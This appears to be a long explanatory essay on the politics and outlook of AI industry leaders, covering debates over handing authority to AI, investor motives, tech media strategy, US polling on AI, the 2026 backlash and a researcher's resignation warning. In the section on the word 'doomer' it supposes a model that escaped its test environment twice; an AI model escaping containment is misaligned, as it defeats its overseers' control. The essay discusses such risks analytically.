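A different disagreement arose that November over whether people should stay in charge even if AI makes better decisions. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think people will, and in many cases should, give authority to superintelligent systems. Their usual example is the self-driving car. They say that once statistics show it is safer than a human driver, insisting on driving yourself is irrational and endangers other people.

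Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman also called for people to keep control over the future. Neither named Anthropic, but Mills collected remarks by Amodei that sounded like what they opposed. Amodei had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. His essay "Machines of Loving Grace" described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using values derived from human ones. But he had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

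Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI must remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it finish a task such as designing a cancer drug. He accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, agreed with Amodei (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

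The distinction works well for a car, because the passenger still chooses where to go, but less well when the task is itself a public decision. An AI given the task of ranking patients for liver transplants is also deciding who lives. A government that delegated thousands of such tasks could hand over much of its power without voting to do so. The economy that Amodei described in 2024 is closer to government than to driving, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that his reply did not address his earlier remarks. But he had offered that economy as one possibility among several, so it is weak evidence that he wants AI to rule.

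Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in a lecture at Harvard in October that people in AI share a "silent consensus" that machines will take over the running of companies and governments. He said they agree because they think this is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). The accelerationists, who appeal to physics, also think it is inevitable, but they welcome it.

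Nadella wrote in September that AI is "not worth pursuing" unless it helps humanity and remains under human control, according to Huamani. This condition does not settle which decisions people have to keep for themselves.

### Can someone fear AI and keep building it?

*AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (Umoh, 2026) describes leaders who call AI potentially catastrophic while racing to make it more powerful. In *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) mocks Altman for this: "If only there was someone who could do something about it." The joke is only partly fair, because Altman can stop OpenAI but not Google or the Chinese labs.

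The usual defense of building powerful AI is that if it is coming anyway, it is better for careful people to build it than to leave it to careless ones. Amodei argues that a careful lab also leads other labs to improve, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

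Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 10% without Anthropic. Competition from its models makes rivals hurry, which adds two percentage points, but its example makes them more careful, which subtracts three. Anthropic would then lower the risk to 9%, and its head, Dario Amodei, could warn about that 9% without contradicting himself. If it instead added three points and subtracted two, it would raise the risk to 11% and ought to close. Nobody can measure either effect well, and Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

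Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the bargain is a bad one because Anthropic's success encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety, and even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place, as Amodei partly concedes. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk, but Lifland thinks it would take many years, longer than the American lead over China. If he is right, a careful lab inside the race cannot make the risk small. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown.

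Anyone can also use this defense. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI partly because they distrusted Google. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to build AI more carefully, and Musk later started xAI because he distrusted them all. The founders of each new lab had a sincere argument for starting it, and together they created a faster race than any of them wanted.

Someone can consistently fear AI and build it, but only if they would stop once their reasons for building no longer held. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible. Outsiders can't easily check that promise, although the independent evaluators he has admitted to the company could help. A builder can also consistently ask for rules that bind their own company, since no lab can slow the race alone. Amodei's November principles would let the government block the training of a dangerous model as well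 as its release. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October, which would have made Anthropic's own models hard to block, is much harder to reconcile with his warnings.

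## Is the outlook conviction, self-interest or both?

The outlook reflects both conviction and self-interest. Many builders believed in markets and technology before they had any money, so wealth cannot explain the core of their outlook. But several famous investors changed parties just when new rules and taxes threatened their business, and their public positions often favor their own holdings. Critics have proposed several ways money could shape the ideas. Sympathizers answer that founders became optimists by succeeding at things experts had called impossible.

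### Stories that raise money

Adrian Daub, who teaches literature at Stanford, thinks grand ideas help founders sell risky ventures. A startup with no profits has to persuade engineers to take shares in place of part of their salary, and investors to risk money they will probably lose. Both find a plan to remake civilization more appealing than a plan to sell software. In *Complex saviours* (2022), The Economist's profile of the builder class, Daub called such stories "incredibly convenient for their business models."

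Daub's best evidence is that ideas change meaning when companies adopt them. The economist Joseph Schumpeter wrote of "creative destruction", in which new products continually ruin established firms, and he doubted that capitalism would survive in the long run. Founders pitching to investors use "disruption" simply as praise. A review of Daub's 2020 book *What Tech Calls Thinking* from the Clayman Institute for Gender Research quotes his argument that treating each problem as new "deprives the public of the analytic tools" it used on earlier ones. For example, people who accept that Uber is a technology platform may not ask why it should escape the rules for taxi companies.

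Fundraising can't be the whole explanation, because many billionaires who no longer need investors still write essays about grand ideas. Status is a likelier motive for them. In Programmable Mutter's *Silicon Valley is an aristocratic culture*, Henry Farrell compares the Valley to an aristocracy and says book learning does "a different kind of cultural work" there than in Washington.

Daub's explanation has changed. In his 2026 book, *What Tech Calls Governing*, he writes that technology companies "have stopped promising us the world and are instead content to dominate it." An excerpt in *New book takes on the dominance of Silicon Valley billionaires*, from the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, traces this change in the companies to the pandemic, when very rich men had to follow the same rules as everyone else. In May 2020 Elon Musk reopened Tesla's factory against county orders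 and asked that, if the police arrested anyone, they arrest only him. Daub thinks such men felt humiliated. Musk also had a simpler motive, because a closed factory loses money every day.

David Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, sees "a profound connection between futurity and finance". If investors think a startup has a 2% chance of becoming worth $1 trillion and will otherwise be worthless, they should value it at about $20 billion. If its founder persuades them that the chance is 3%, the company is worth $10 billion more before it has sold anything. It can then sell shares at the higher price and spend the money on engineers, chips and power plants. That makes the predicted future more likely and leaves less money and talent for alternatives, so the people with the most convincing predictions gain control over what gets built now.

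The investors don't have to believe the forecast. In a passage reprinted in Velcro City's *two verbs in one*, Karpf compares the stock market to John Maynard Keynes's beauty contest, in which newspaper readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will choose. An investor who doubts Musk may still buy Tesla shares if they expect others to believe him. Fred Turner once suggested that ideology is Silicon Valley's true product, according to Crooked Timber (2023).

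Karpf goes too far in saying that the value of most of the largest companies rests mainly on "vibes". Apple, Microsoft and Alphabet each earn roughly $100 billion a year. His theory fits Tesla better, since investors have long valued it far above carmakers that sell many more cars. The theory is also hard to disprove, because a cheerful forecast makes a product sound useful and a frightening one makes it sound powerful. A fair test would compare the dates of bold forecasts and fundraising. Karpf offers a little evidence from May 2025, when OpenAI continued its regular big announcements by buying a hardware startup that had no product to show yet.

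### Opinions that match the portfolio

In September 2024 an essay in The New York Review of Books noted that almost all of Donald Trump's prominent supporters in Silicon Valley were venture capitalists, and sought an explanation in how they make a living. American venture funds raised a record $173 billion in 2022, but fundraising fell by 60% in 2023 as interest rates rose. Investors also found it harder to sell their startups, because few companies were going public and the Biden administration's antitrust policy discouraged large companies from buying startups.

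Biden's proposed tax on the very rich threatened them more directly. Households worth over $100 million would have paid at least 25% of their income, including gains on assets they had not sold. If a startup's investors raise its official value from $500 million to $1 billion, one who owns a tenth of it gains $50 million on paper. At present he owes nothing on that gain until he sells, but under the plan he could have owed $12.5 million. The tax authorities would also have had the final say on what the startup was worth, which investors are used to deciding for themselves.

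Marc Andreessen called the tax "the final straw", although according to the essay it had no chance of passing Congress. Such anger over a tax so unlikely to pass suggests that money was not the only motive, and the essay also cites hurt feelings. Bill Clinton and Barack Obama had treated founders as heroes, and Ben Horowitz recalled fondly that Obama "was always interested in what business had to say." Biden, by contrast, left Musk out of a meeting of electric-car makers in 2021.

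The main evidence against this account is that the slump also hit the more than 800 venture capitalists who pledged to support Kamala Harris. The economics of venture capital therefore explains what the converts complained about, but not why they converted when so many of their colleagues did not.

In *The New Legislators of Silicon Valley*, published in The Ideas Letter, Evgeny Morozov, a longtime critic of the industry, looks at particular investments. He borrows the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman's distinction between intellectuals who interpret the world and "legislators" who tell society how to live. Morozov says technology investors start as interpreters, describing a future they present as inevitable, and then demand the policies that this future requires, which tend to help companies they own.

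His examples include Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who published an article in January 2024 saying that Ukraine was losing the drone war, a few months after launching a drone company. Sam Altman warns that AI will eliminate jobs and recommends a basic income. He also co-founded Worldcoin, which scans people's irises and could one day help distribute such payments. Peter Thiel called investing by environmental and social standards an "ideological cartel" and backed a fund that opposed it.

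A match between opinions and investments proves little by itself, because anyone who sincerely expects drones to decide wars has a good reason to invest in them. The order of events is better evidence. Schmidt led a federal commission on AI and national security several years before he started the drone company, and Altman favored a basic income before Worldcoin existed. In both cases the belief seems to have come first. But an investor who has put a fortune into a belief also has a financial reason to keep it.

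Morozov most fears that these men will use government to make their predictions come true. The investors who thought WeWork was the future of offices lost money. An investor who has bet on cryptocurrency and has friends in the White House can instead try to change the rules that hold it back.

### Utopia as a motive

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres think the ideas came before the money. They blame the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most tasks, on a group of beliefs they call TESCREAL. The acronym covers extropians, rationalists, effective altruists and four related groups. Transhumanists want to enhance people with technology, singularitarians expect a superhuman machine fairly soon, cosmists hope to spread new kinds of minds through space, and longtermists give great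 weight to the distant future. Torres dates the movement to the early 1990s in a later summary, *TESCREAL*, and traces its roots to Russian Cosmism and twentieth-century eugenics.

The early history of the labs is the best evidence for this. DeepMind's founders reached Thiel, an early investor, through Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, and Anthropic's first backers included major donors to effective altruism. The link to eugenics also has some basis, since Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. But that is poor evidence about the motives of an engineer who joined OpenAI in 2022. According to Programmable Mutter's *We need to escape the Gernsback Continuum*, the science writer Adam Becker thinks the Valley's picture of the future borrows heavily from a more innocent source, the science fiction of the 1950s and 1960s.

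The obvious objection to the TESCREAL label is that it groups together people who oppose each other. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, points out that it covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and Andreessen, who thinks delay kills people. Torres, as Brennan notes, also supports a moratorium on AI research, and so is much closer to Yudkowsky on policy than Andreessen is. The label also attributes the whole set of beliefs to people who hold only one of them. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle space.

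Brennan still finds the label useful for describing what the two sides take for granted. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both expect AI to transform the world and want intelligent life to spread through space, just as Democrats and Republicans both believe in elections and free speech, however much they fight. Torres argues in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that the most significant difference between accelerationists and longtermists is how dangerous they think AGI would be. Guillaume Verdon puts the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe at "zero or near zero". Some insiders also see the resemblance. In *Reconciling Effective Altruism and E/acc*, Torenberg proposed that the two movements unite against the "AI ethics tribe", to which Gebru belongs.

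The beliefs that both sides share can explain why a few people set out to build AGI around 2010, when most researchers considered the goal slightly disreputable, but not why one side wants to race and the other wants to stop. They also do less to explain the hundreds of billions of dollars invested since, much of it by companies with no interest in immortality. The AI Now Institute points to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which reportedly defined AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profits. Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, thinks the philosophies barely matter. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, she calls both effective altruism and effective accelerationism a "thin philosophical veneer" on the industry's usual impulses.

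### What founders learn from success

Founders usually attribute their optimism to experience. Experts doubted that a private company could build a cheap orbital rocket, and SpaceX's first three launches failed. The fourth reached orbit in 2008, and seven years later the company landed a booster upright, a step toward reusing its rockets. Someone who has lived through that has evidence that confident experts can be wrong and that persistence can succeed. Investors learn a similar lesson from the few investments that produce most of their profits. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla says that "the only thing that's important is something that's improbable", a remark that Startup-Book's *The Power Law and Venture Capital* takes from Sebastian Mallaby's history of the business.

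Patrick Collison's optimism began even earlier. He grew up in Ireland as it went from one of the poorer countries in Western Europe to one of the richest. He likes to quote the economist Robert Lucas, who wrote that once people start thinking about growth, it is hard to think about anything else. Collison told The Economist that he was "Lucas-pilled by my upbringing". He has also acted on this belief without obvious profit to himself, co-founding the Arc Institute, which has raised $650 million to try new ways of organizing scientific research. *Complex saviours* concludes that if builders with such ambitions inspire others to take on hard technology, "their lofty theorising will have been worth it."

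Learning from successful founders can mislead, because failed founders rarely get to teach the opposite lesson. Suppose experts tell 1,000 founders that their ideas will fail, and are right about 950 of them. The other 50 become rich and famous, and each can truthfully say that the experts were wrong about their company. Anyone who listened only to those 50 would think experts were always wrong, when they were right 95% of the time.

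Experience also cannot be the only source of the outlook, because the computer science students in the 2018 Stanford survey already shared many of the founders' views on markets, and most of them had founded nothing. Experience doesn't settle what to think about AI either. Dario Amodei, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg have all built things that skeptics dismissed, yet Amodei and Musk fear a catastrophe and Zuckerberg does not. They may all have learned from their success that AI will become very powerful, but they could not have learned from it that such AI would be safe.

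### What a responsible elite would need

Tanner Greer takes the builders' ambitions seriously but thinks good intentions are not enough. His American Affairs essay *The Making of a Techno-Nationalist Elite* reviews *The Technological Republic*, by Palantir's chief executive, Alexander Karp, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska. Karp and Zamiska complain that brilliant engineers waste their talent on lifestyle apps and forget their debt to the country that made them rich. Greer largely agrees, but argues that exhortation cannot make patriots of people "who have never been trained to think of themselves as stewards of a state."

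He looks for a model in the industrialists, bankers and politicians who led the United States for about 70 years after the Civil War. Before the war, rich Americans were loyal mainly to their own regions, and by 1860 no more than half a dozen railroads crossed a state line. The war brought the Northern elite together. Between a third and a half of each Harvard class from 1855 to 1861 joined the fighting, businessmen raised regiments, and bankers sold the government's bonds. Afterward they built a national market, and their families intermarried. New boarding schools taught their sons to expect a life of public duty as well as privilege.

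This elite made a great deal of money from policies it sincerely believed in, and it shared the gains with people whose votes it needed. High tariffs protected small manufacturers as well as large ones, and the revenue paid for pensions for Union veterans. When the government ran short, J. P. Morgan lent $2.5 million to the Army payroll so that the pensions would not stop. Greer's history implies that it may not be useful to ask whether an elite acts from conviction or interest, because a successful one arranges for the policies it believes in to benefit both itself and its allies.

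In politics, today's builders have money but not much else. In The Scholar's Stage's *Book Notes*, Greer describes relations between the technologists and the rest of the Republican coalition as tense. Musk's time in government fits Greer's argument. He had the president's ear and almost unlimited funds, but no party of his own, and he left within months. Hecker, in *The technologists who would rule*, suggests a "Prosperity Society" that would train policy experts and candidates, much as the Federalist Society has done with conservative judges. He also wants builders to ensure that everyone shares the prosperity from new technology, including AI.

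A reader on The Scholar's Stage challenged Greer's history, arguing that if one elite had governed, it would not have faced constant antitrust cases, rate wars and rebellious third parties. Hecker adds that the same period brought slums, widespread corruption and the violent suppression of strikes, which is why many workers would not have called this elite responsible.

Greer's harshest charge is that Karp and Zamiska demand a national purpose without ever saying what it should be. The charge doesn't fit the whole book, which is most specific about security technology, a field close to Palantir's own business. Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* describes how they defend facial recognition for the police and accuse people who oppose armed police drones of fearing the unknown.

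### Cases that separate the explanations

People who argue against their own financial interest give the best evidence of conviction, but clear cases are rare. Altman's proposed tax on large companies would have cost him money if the startups he backed had grown large. These include Helion, a fusion company in which he has invested $375 million. But Congress was never likely to pass the tax, so proposing it cost him nothing. The founders who told researchers in 2017 that they supported higher taxes on the rich were not risking any money either.

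Money already spent is better evidence. *Regressive Futuring* (Grybos, 2026) treats Zuckerberg's visions of the future as an attempt to rebrand after the public turned against his company. In 2021 he renamed Facebook "Meta" after the metaverse, a virtual world in which he expected people to work and socialize. The division responsible for it has since lost more than $60 billion. He could have rebranded for much less, so he probably believed in the metaverse too.

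Other cases are less clear than they first appear. The defense startups in Thiel's network stood to profit from a second Trump term, yet The New York Review of Books reported in September 2024 that Karp was still a Democrat and that Thiel had not donated to Trump's campaign. Thiel had, however, already spent $15 million to help elect JD Vance, by then Trump's running mate, to the Senate. In June 2025 Musk attacked Trump's budget bill for adding to the national debt, even though the quarrel put his companies' government contracts at risk. But the bill also ended tax credits for electric car buyers.

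Andreessen is the best-known investor whose politics changed along with his investments. A writer who met him in the mid-1990s remembered a cheerful internet idealist (Fortune, 2026). In 2022 his firm raised a $4.5 billion cryptocurrency fund. The Securities and Exchange Commission was suing crypto companies at the time because it considered most digital currencies to be securities, subject to its rules. By July 2024 he was calling the government's treatment of the industry a "reign of terror" and endorsing Trump. The timing fits self-interest, but lockdowns and employee protests in the same years angered other executives who owned little cryptocurrency.

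People can also show how deeply they believed in an alliance by how they act once it becomes embarrassing. After a year of Trump's second term, Jasmine Sun noticed "a sense of embarrassment and a sense of retreat" among former liberals who had backed him. The magazine The Argument places Andreessen and Horowitz in that group, but describes Thiel's hostility to established institutions as earnest and more likely to last.

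e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* is more cynical about Thiel and argues that the Antichrist in his lectures stands for his business competitors. But the people he named were Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg, and neither of them competes with Palantir. Strict AI rules could certainly hurt his investments. But he already owned part of DeepMind in the years when he was giving money to Yudkowsky's institute, so a new stake in AI cannot explain why he turned against it.

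## Has the outlook changed what the public thinks about AI?

Techno-optimists have not won over the American public. About half of Americans feel more concerned than excited about AI, the same share as in August 2023, ten weeks before Marc Andreessen posted his manifesto. About two thirds want more regulation. The optimists have probably had more success with founders, investors and some politicians, their main audience. Polls cannot isolate the effect of their message, but worries about jobs and electricity bills probably did far more than any essay to turn people against the industry in 2026.

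### Going direct

Andreessen Horowitz made its name partly by courting journalists, then deliberately gave up on them and began publishing its own story, according to Newcomer's *The Unauthorized Story of Andreessen Horowitz*. Benedict Evans, a former analyst at the firm, likes to call it "a media company that monetizes through VC". People in the industry call bypassing the press "going direct". A founder writes an essay, posts it on X and discusses it for an hour on a sympathetic podcast, so no reporter chooses which parts reach the public.

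Some builders think they have no choice but to address the public directly. On a16z's podcast, Srinivasan and Torenberg (2025) blamed hostile coverage of technology on the collapse of newspapers' business model and discussed why going direct is "no longer optional". That November, *What is New Media?* (Torenberg, Danco and colleagues, 2025) introduced an in-house team that helps the firm's startups "win the narrative battle online". The firm also began releasing its podcast and newsletter five times a week. By its own count in 2026, it had a million followers on X, a quarter of a million newsletter subscribers and a million podcast downloads a month.

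Those numbers are large for an investment firm but small compared with the US population. A million downloads over about 22 episodes is roughly 45,000 per episode, or one download for every 6,000 American adults. Clips on social media reach many more people. But much of the team's work is launching products and finding recruits for startups, which has little to do with public opinion on AI risk.

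Four investors, including David Sacks and Chamath Palihapitiya, host the podcast All-In. The Information values the show for revealing how Silicon Valley's power brokers think, but when it asked the hosts to check facts for an article, two of them replied with poop emojis. The Rebooting describes a growing group of friendly outlets that venture firms control or subsidize. It portrays TBPN, a talk show that streams about 15 hours a week, as the kind of coverage the industry's leaders want. According to Axios' *Silicon Valley is building its own news-industrial complex* (2026), OpenAI bought TBPN in April 2026 for hundreds of millions of dollars and put it under Sam Altman's chief political strategist. The same month, Andreessen Horowitz helped start a 24-hour livestream in which well-known X users react to the news.

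Long conversations suit a complicated subject, and a listener learns more about how Andreessen reasons from two hours with him than from a newspaper quotation. But a host who owns shares in a guest's company has little reason to ask what would happen if the guest were wrong.

### Arguing about character

The builders and their allies also share a vocabulary. A "doomer" expects AI to cause a catastrophe, a "decel" wants to decelerate progress, and "gatekeepers" stand in the way of "builders". Jasmine Sun told Qureshi that accelerationists picture doomers as people who would have remained peasants on the farm and never allowed the Industrial Revolution. She said "doomer" has been an "extremely effective insult" in Washington.

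Words like "doomer" and "builder" shift attention from the risk to people's character. Suppose a researcher reports that a model escaped from its test environment twice last month. Her colleagues can check the records, ask how much damage it could have done, and argue about whether better security would be enough. If someone calls her a doomer, they may end up discussing whether she is gloomy instead. Praise can have the same effect. A "builder" sounds brave and energetic, but brave and energetic people can still be wrong about whether their product is safe.

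The industry's opponents do this too. Hart-Landsberg (2026), in *Tech billionaires, the AI threat and resistance*, writes of "tech oligarchs who are happy to destroy our lives" for profit. He places Dario Amodei in the same community as Peter Thiel, and readers could easily miss that the two men disagree about whether governments should restrain AI. "Tech bro" is vaguer still, since it mostly describes a man's manners. "Oligarch" at least contains a testable claim, that a few rich men use their money to control the government. But a man with too much political influence could still be right that a particular rule is bad.

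By 2026, "doomer" had spread to writers who do not mean it as an insult. Fortune's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) uses the word in its headline but examines a warning about extinction quite seriously. Counting the word in news stories would therefore exaggerate how many journalists share the builders' contempt. A good content analysis would have to separate writers who use the label from those who quote it or joke about it.

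### What the polls found

The fullest comparison of experts with the public comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. They recruited the public through random sampling of home addresses and weighted the answers to match the population. The experts were authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, and their answers represent only those who replied. One question asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned.

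| Answer | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Little or no confidence that companies will use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |
| More worried about too little regulation than too much | about 60% | 56% |

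The experts were much more hopeful about AI than the public, but they were almost as suspicious of the companies and about as worried that regulation would be too weak. This suggests that people can be optimistic about a technology without opposing rules for it.

These experts are a poor stand-in for the builder class, because someone can present papers at conferences without having founded or financed anything. Still, experts who work in the industry do seem to have more confidence in the companies. Among those at private businesses, 39% had little or no confidence in them, compared with 60% of those at universities.

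Pew has asked since 2021 whether people feel more excited or more concerned about AI, with slightly different wording in the first year. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the share of each age group that felt more concerned than excited.

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
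| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Nearly all of the overall rise came between mid-December 2022 and the first week of August 2023, according to the dates in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). ChatGPT had been out for two weeks when that period began. By the end, millions of people had tried a chatbot, and the news had covered both the open letter calling for a pause and the statement about extinction. Andreessen's essay "Why AI Will Save the World" also appeared in those months, but his manifesto came later, so it cannot have caused the rise.

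Overall concern has been flat since 2023, but it rose 13 points among people under 30 and fell 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Young adults are now more worried than the older group, although they were much less worried when Pew began asking.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows a different pattern from Pew's. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, fell to 31% by 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Both polls can be right, because a person may feel nervous about AI while thinking that it has so far done about as much good as harm. Our World in Data warns that few surveys repeat the same question about AI long enough to reveal a trend, so Pew's pattern should not be treated as a complete account of public opinion.

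Experience with chatbots has not made people enthusiastic about AI, and many seem to like the product but dislike where the industry is going. In February 2026, 49% of adults said they used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024, although Pew changed the wording of the question in between. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 30% of adults thought chatbots made them more productive and only 5% less productive. But 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, and just 2% said too slowly.

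Later polls found strong support for rules on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported on a September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's polling center. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out the same month, and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed in October.

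| Subject | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 25% about right, 8% too slow | Labow |
| Amount of regulation | 66% want more, 12% want less | Navigator Research |
| Independent safety standards, even if they slow AI down | 86% support, 9% oppose | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 24% a lot or some, 74% little or none | Quinnipiac University Poll |
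| Possible threat to human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll |

Navigator Research is aligned with the Democrats, but its result is similar to the others. It found that 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation, and 54% of Republicans in the AP-NORC survey thought AI was developing too fast. Few people want to abandon the technology. Quinnipiac found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred that they slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also concluded that Americans want to slow AI development without stopping it.

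Fear of extinction from AI is widespread, but it is not a political priority for most people. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction ranked two other issues higher. They may have thought politicians could do nothing about the risk, or they may have agreed with a frightening statement without thinking much about it.

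Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can be very concerned about it without calling it likely, so the 27% in that survey and the 73% in Quinnipiac's do not show that fear nearly tripled over the summer. Quinnipiac also found that more people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%). Builders seem about as worried as the public, judging by an undated YouGov survey in which 43% of people who had worked in the technology industry feared that some technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans.

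### The backlash of 2026

Much of the anger in 2026 was about issues such as jobs, not extinction. McClain and Park report that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026 in Pew's surveys, and from 61% to 73% among adults under 30. Gallup found that 79% expected fewer jobs over the next ten years. Andreessen's promise that technology raises everyone's wages has convinced very few people, and only 5% in the Pew survey expected AI to create more jobs than it destroys.

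Data centers, the huge buildings full of computers that train and run AI, gave people something nearby to oppose. Lichtenberg cites three groups of pollsters and researchers who found that opinion shifted from a roughly even split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, at least 71% of Americans opposed a data center in their own area, which made it less popular than a nuclear plant. In another poll he cites, 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction.

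Parents had their own reasons for alarm. In his 2023 essay, Andreessen promised that every child would have an "infinitely helpful" AI tutor. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* criticized this claim because millions of children still lacked clean water and food. Since then, the families of several teenagers who killed themselves have sued Character.AI and OpenAI, saying that chatbots contributed to the deaths. Andreessen Horowitz had led a $150 million investment in Character.AI, whose users talk to invented companions. Parents had doubts about technology and children even before AI entered the question, and YouGov found that 79% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on children's development.

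These complaints brought together people who rarely cooperate. Sun describes a coalition of labor unions worried about jobs, social conservatives alarmed by AI companions, environmentalists fighting data centers, and people who object to the federal government overriding state laws. A few opponents have turned to violence. Someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house, and someone else shot at the home of a politician who had supported a data center.

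Sun argues that people protest because they have no better way to influence the industry. When factories automated in the twentieth century, unions could demand safer work and a share of the gains. Most office workers today have no union, and hardly anyone knows a person at an AI lab, so people object to data centers at town meetings or boo graduation speakers who praise AI. Her account fits the fact that the protests are local, though unions did not prevent every violent conflict over machines or wages.

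After a discussion with AI executives, Sun concluded that advertising could no longer repair the industry's reputation. People admit that AI helps them write emails, she says, but they don't think this is worth the risk of losing their jobs or their lives. When executives promise to cure all diseases, people ask where the cures are. She thinks visible medical breakthroughs and a real share of the profits would change more minds. Basic income, the founders' favorite way to share the profits, may not help, because she says it is unpopular with Americans, most of whom want to work.

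### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's warning reached an audience that was already suspicious of the industry. On September 8, 2026, he announced on X that he had left Anthropic and wrote, "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Two days later the post had more than 150 million views, according to Forlini (2026). Jan Leike's similar message when he left OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 and wrote that "the world is in peril", got about one million. A view means only that the post appeared on a screen, and the same person can be counted several times, but the difference is still very large.

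This resignation stood out for the response it drew. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said publicly that Coxon was right and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Another senior researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior people at AI companies tend to be more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the danger "scary as hell", and the independent senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development.

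Critics quickly accused the company's researchers of exaggerating to raise its valuation. That accusation fits Coxon poorly, because he gave up his unvested shares by leaving, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Forlini wrote that he had frightened people without telling them what to do, a complaint that is harder to dismiss.

Lichtenberg also considers a less rational cause, which Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran call an "availability cascade". People judge a danger partly by how easily examples come to mind. Each person who shares a warning makes it more familiar to others, who then find it more believable and share it too. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right or that people were hysterical.

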